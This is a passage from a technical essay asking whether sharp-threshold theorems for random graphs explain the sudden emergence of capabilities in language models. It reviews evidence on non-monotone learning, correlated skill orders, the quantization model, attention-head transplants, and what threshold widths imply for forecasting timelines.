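Attention may also help to explain the third phase in the formal-language experiment. Lubana and colleagues report in a preprint that when the network processes descriptive sentences, its attention to the subject increases substantially after about step 30,000, in the range where other measures change. Replacing attention patterns could distinguish this explanation from percolation. If patterns from a later checkpoint made an earlier one accept unseen pairs, the earlier network would already have been trained on enough pairs and lacked only the right attention. If the replacement had no effect until the network had been trained on more pairs, that would favour percolation.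 Another test would be to add attention heads without changing the data. This should make the transition happen earlier if it depends on learning the right attention pattern, but the percolation threshold depends only on which pairs the network has been trained on.

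## Whether trained networks meet the conditions of the threshold theorems

Applying a threshold theorem to a language model requires choosing the random elements. Suppose they are the components a network can learn, such as single skills or links between skills. Then p is the probability that training produces a given component, and f(p) is the probability that the trained network has some capability that depends on these components. The sharp-threshold theorems assume that components are learned independently and that learning another one never destroys the capability. Some of the theorems also require symmetry. Even if these conditions hold, a capability that requires only a few components may have a coarse threshold.

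### Can training remove a capability?

A large total influence guarantees a steep curve only when the property is monotone. For any property, the slope of f is the expected number of pivotal elements whose addition would create the property, minus the expected number whose addition would destroy it. Adding an element never destroys a monotone property, so nothing is subtracted and the slope equals the total influence. The property that an even number of 1,000 elements are present is not monotone. Every element is always pivotal, so the total influence is 1,000, but f is almost exactly 1/2 for every p between 0.01 and 0.99.

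Larger models sometimes perform worse than smaller ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families, all of which take images as well as text. They compared models of the same family on one type of question at a time. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. Some of these gaps are probably chance. If two models are equally good and there are 30 questions that only one of them gets right, the smaller one has an 18% chance of leading by at least five. Other gaps are too large for chance to explain. On one set of jigsaw puzzles, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and the one with 32 billion scored 62%. The models in a family can also differ in their training data, so size may not be the cause.

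Some declines reverse at larger sizes. In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. The worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because judging each bet by its outcome would give the same answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* shows accuracy on this task starting near chance and falling below it at about 10^22 training operations. According to Saxena and colleagues, Wei and colleagues then found, using a wider range of models, that many such curves are U-shaped.

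A model may also give a wrong answer to a problem it is able to solve. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26 percentage points. But Hakim had selected the problems because the large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have improved their accuracy somewhat.

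Changes within a single training run are better evidence, because the model and its training data stay the same. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models come to prefer the repeated name, "John". The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights all showed the same dip in accuracy.

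This happened because some attention heads learned to copy the repeated name before another head learned to suppress it. Replacing the copying heads' output with their average output on other prompts increased the model's preference for the correct name, so the capability was not monotone in these components, at least for a time.

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a model that learned a rule and then lost it lastingly. The model, which had 11.5 million parameters, learned from web text to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". Its accuracy on such sentences was 94% at step 925 and close to zero by step 3,500, although the evidence for the rule was still in the data. A general preference for "he" had become stronger than the rule. The same rise and fall occurs in the smallest Pythia models, but the collapse disappears by 410 million parameters.

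The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories, where evidence for it is common. Adding evidence to the web text, at up to three times its density in the stories, never produced a recovery that passed the controls. The amount of evidence alone therefore doesn't determine whether the rule survives.

Models can also lose abilities when developers train them further on a narrower task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this loss is largely avoidable if the model has enough capacity and training keeps it close to its original behaviour on general text. Most of the paper's experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, beyond some point, more pretraining made a one-billion-parameter model perform worse after fine-tuning.

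Strict monotonicity is therefore false, but the theorems might still hold with a few exceptions. To estimate how common exceptions are, researchers could transplant randomly chosen components from a later checkpoint into an earlier one and count how often a transplant creates or destroys the capability. If a tenth of the pivotal components were harmful, the slope of f would still be 80% of the total influence. If about half were harmful, researchers could not use the theorems to infer how steep the curve is.

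### Do networks learn components independently?

In the random graph process, the order in which edges arrive in one run is unrelated to the order in another. Language models learn tasks in much more similar orders. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 tasks during training. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 0 means unrelated orders and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was substantially lower when they measured each model against its own best score.

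If some skills are easier than others, networks that learn every skill independently will still tend to learn the easy ones first, so the correlation does not by itself contradict independence. It is stronger evidence that skills have unequal probabilities of being learned.

Composite tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals, test more directly whether one task depends on others. In 54 of 76 composite results, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases. But composites are also harder, and tasks that first appeared at the same checkpoint counted in favour of the expected order.

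In the other 22 cases, the composite emerged before at least one of its components. This fits poorly with Nayak and Varshney's model, which requires a network to have every prerequisite before it can acquire an advanced skill. It seems more plausible that having one skill makes another easier to learn without being strictly required. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which an arrow from skill A to skill B means that training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a method called Skill-It uses such dependencies to choose training data.

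The most damaging kind of dependence affects all components at once. Suppose the random seed raises or lowers every component's probability by the same percentage, which varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10%. Even if the capability switches on at an exact value of p within each run, the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 26% of p_c. Adding more components does not narrow this range. Experiments in which the share of successful seeds rises gradually with model size are consistent with such variation, but they also have other possible explanations.

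Dependence can also prevent a threshold from existing. De Silva and Gao consider random graphs in which every vertex has a prescribed number of edges. Raising those numbers does not always give a graph that contains the earlier one, so a monotone property need not have a threshold.

Counting components over many runs would show how serious the problem is. With 1,000 independent components, each present with probability 1/2, the number a network learns should have a standard deviation of about 16 across seeds. The shared variation of 10% would raise this to about 52. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a hundred small networks if they could identify the components.

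### Unequal frequencies and the quantization model

Symmetry makes every element equally influential, but skills in natural text are very unequal. The best-known model of learning separate skills depends on that inequality. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. In this model, the network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often it uses each one follows a power law.

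Number the quanta from the most to the least frequent, and suppose that the k-th helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)). If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions where it helps, a network that has the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to

(n+1)^(−(1+α)) + (n+2)^(−(1+α)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α.

This is a smooth power law, although the network learns each quantum in a single step. If each quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the loss falls with the same exponent α. If each quantum needs a fixed number of training examples, n grows more slowly with the amount of data, and the exponent is α/(1+α).

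For the smaller Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083. At that value, a network that already has 1,000 quanta lowers its excess loss by less than 0.01% when it learns one more, so individual steps are far too small to see in the loss curve. Halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial subtasks, the most common about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The subtasks' losses each stayed level and then dropped at different times, while the average loss followed a power law. On real text, the Pythia models' loss on some words dropped at one model size, but on most words it fell across several sizes. This is consistent with the quanta model if most predictions use many quanta. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that universal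 discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

Larger experiments have since found steps in ordinary training. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They tracked the loss on individual tokens and fitted each curve with one S-shaped drop. The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times, and the distribution of those times was close to a power law. Combining this distribution with one typical drop reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. Training more on texts whose tokens the model was about to learn made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

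These results support the idea that a smooth total loss can hide many local changes, but they don't identify the quanta. A curve with only one drop cannot represent a token that improves in several stages. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits up the changes in loss and finds breakthroughs while the loss on individual tokens is smooth, so the loss on even a single token may combine several processes.

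Other work has changed the assumptions of the quantization model:

- *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) lets the network learn each skill along a smooth S-shaped curve. As *Position* (2025) explains, it still assumes that no two skills apply to the same input.
- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually predicts too slow an improvement with training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, gives both the same exponent.
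- *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a law in which model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit the number of quanta.

The main problem for the threshold theorems is that the rarest skill can dominate. With α = 0.083, the 1,000th quantum needs about 147 times as much data as the 10th. By the time a network is learning the 1,000th, it has long had the 10th, so a capability that needs both depends almost entirely on the rarer one. Such a capability is close to a dictatorship, and it appears only as abruptly as the network learns that one quantum. If learning the quantum takes 100 examples, and their number in the training data is Poisson, the window is about 26% of the threshold. With 10,000 examples, it is 2.6%. The width does not depend on how many other skills the network could learn.

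Thresholds can exist even when frequencies are unequal. De Silva and Gao prove that if a monotone property has an intermediate probability, multiplying all the underlying probabilities by a factor that tends to infinity makes the property almost certain. The non-uniform Kahn–Kalai theorem helps locate such transitions, but neither result shows that they are sharp.

Symmetry is also a stronger condition than necessary, since Kalai and Lifshitz require only small Shapley values. Researchers could look for a dominant skill by recording, over many runs, which skill was learned last before the capability appeared. If the skills were learned in a uniformly random order, the frequency with which each came last would estimate its Shapley value. In real training, these frequencies would show directly whether the timing of the capability usually depends on the same skill or on any of hundreds, varying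 from run to run.

### How many components does a capability need?

Suppose a capability needs five particular components, each present independently with probability p. The network then has the capability with probability p⁵, which is 10% at p = 0.63, 50% at 0.87 and 90% at 0.98. A present component is pivotal if removing it would make the network lose the capability. The expected number of such components is 5p⁵, which never exceeds 5. By analogy with Friedgut's theorem, the capability should therefore have a coarse threshold, however large the network is.

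Having several ways to succeed lowers the threshold without making it sharp. If any one of 1,000 separate sets of five components is enough, the probability of success rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.16 to 0.30. In relative terms, this window is even wider than before.

A capability with a long list of required components looks more abrupt, but this depends on whether one measures the change in p or the proportional change in 1 − p, the probability that a given component is missing. For the probability of having the capability to go from 10% to 90% with 100 required components, p only has to rise from 0.977 to 0.999, but 1 − p must fall from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. With five components, 1 − p must fall from 37% to 2.1%, a factor of about 18. If each improvement in training halves 1 − p, both capabilities take a little over four halvings to cover this range.

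Trained networks can also build internal features gradually before they suddenly master an entire task, as *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes. This resembles an AND of several components, although the paper doesn't show how many components the task needs.

A capability would resemble the properties with sharp thresholds only if it depended on many components and no small set of them nearly decided it. At least two kinds of capability could plausibly fit. A judgement based on hundreds of weak clues would resemble a majority vote. Reliability across an entire field would resemble graph connectivity, because any remaining gap causes failure, just as one isolated vertex keeps a graph disconnected. Both examples are guesses, since nobody has shown that a trained network has a capability with this structure.

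The available evidence suggests that these capabilities depend largely on small sets of attention heads. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, at most 16 heads accounted for most of a sudden improvement. Dahiya and Blondin recovered 35–68% of the eventual improvement in the model's preference for the correct name by transplanting only the mature parameters of one suppressing head into an early checkpoint. In Li and Sreedhar's runs where the pronoun rule survived, a single head accounted for 75–90% of the preference for the correct pronoun. These heads act much like the boosters in Friedgut's and Bourgain's theorems. But all these models had at most about a billion parameters, and researchers tend to study tasks simple enough to trace to a few heads.

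A coarse threshold requires the booster to stay small as the system grows, so the result for one network is not enough to show one. An experiment could find the smallest transplant that raises the success rate from 50% to 90% in models of several sizes, and compare its effect with that of transplanting the same number of random components. The capability would be local if 16 heads were enough at every size, but it might be global if the number needed kept growing with the model.

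### Converting windows into time

The theorems use edge probability as their input, while forecasts of AI capabilities use calendar time. Converting between them requires three assumptions: that the probability of an edge is proportional to the amount of training data, that data grows as the square root of computation, as in the framework of Nayak and Varshney, and that the computation used for the largest models grows fivefold a year.

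Under these assumptions p grows by a factor of √5, or 2.24, each year. A window in which p rises by a factor r then takes ln r/ln 2.24 years:

| Property | Type of threshold | Increase in p from 10% to 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a triangle | Coarse | 2.8-fold | 15 months |
| Connectivity, 1,000,000 vertices | Sharp | 24% | 3 months |
| Containing a 15-vertex clique | Coarse | 3% | 2 weeks |
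| A component with half of 1,000,000 vertices | Sharp | 0.4% | Under 2 days |

Nobody has measured a real skill graph, so these times are only an illustration. They show that knowing whether a threshold is sharp or coarse is not enough to predict how quickly a capability would appear. The size of the graph also matters, though only moderately for connectivity. The connectivity window would last about six months with 1,000 skills and two months with a billion.

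The growth rate of computation has a limited effect on these times. If computation grew threefold a year, every time in the table would be 46% longer. If the number of skills also grew in proportion to model size, the mean degree would grow as fast as computation, and the triangle's window would take about eight months to cross.

The rule for forming links matters much more. In Nayak and Varshney's model, accuracy on five-skill tasks takes about 14 months to rise from 10% to 90% if one joint occurrence is enough to link two skills, but less than four weeks if a link needs 34. Forecasting with a random-graph model therefore requires measuring how much data a link needs.

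### Can the theorems hold approximately?

Defenders of the random-graph approach can reply that networks need not meet every condition exactly. A few harmful components reduce the slope of f without making it flat, and sharp transitions also occur without full symmetry. For example, random graphs whose vertices have different expected degrees can still become connected when their last isolated vertex disappears. If the least connected type makes up a fixed share of the vertices, the relative width of the transition to connectivity shrinks like 1/ln n.

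Wang and colleagues provide some support for this reply. In their examples, the loss on a given token dropped at nearly the same time in three runs with different seeds. Shared random variation may therefore be small for much of what a model learns, even though some whole capabilities appear at very different times or in only some runs.

But results without symmetry have other requirements. The edges in those random graphs are still independent, and the bound of Kalai and Lifshitz does not give a narrow window if one component usually decides the outcome. The experiments on attention heads suggest that a few components can decide the outcome, at least in small models. The defence is therefore most convincing for capabilities that depend on many components of similar importance, which researchers would first have to identify.

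Artificial languages like the one Lubana and colleagues used would allow a direct test, because researchers can choose the number of skills and the links between them. If a capability behaved like connectivity, its relative window would shrink from about 45% with 1,000 skills to 27% with 100,000, while the window of a capability that needs five fixed components would stay the same. With a hundred seeds at each of ten amounts of data, the test would take 1,000 training runs for every number of skills, which is practical only for very small networks.
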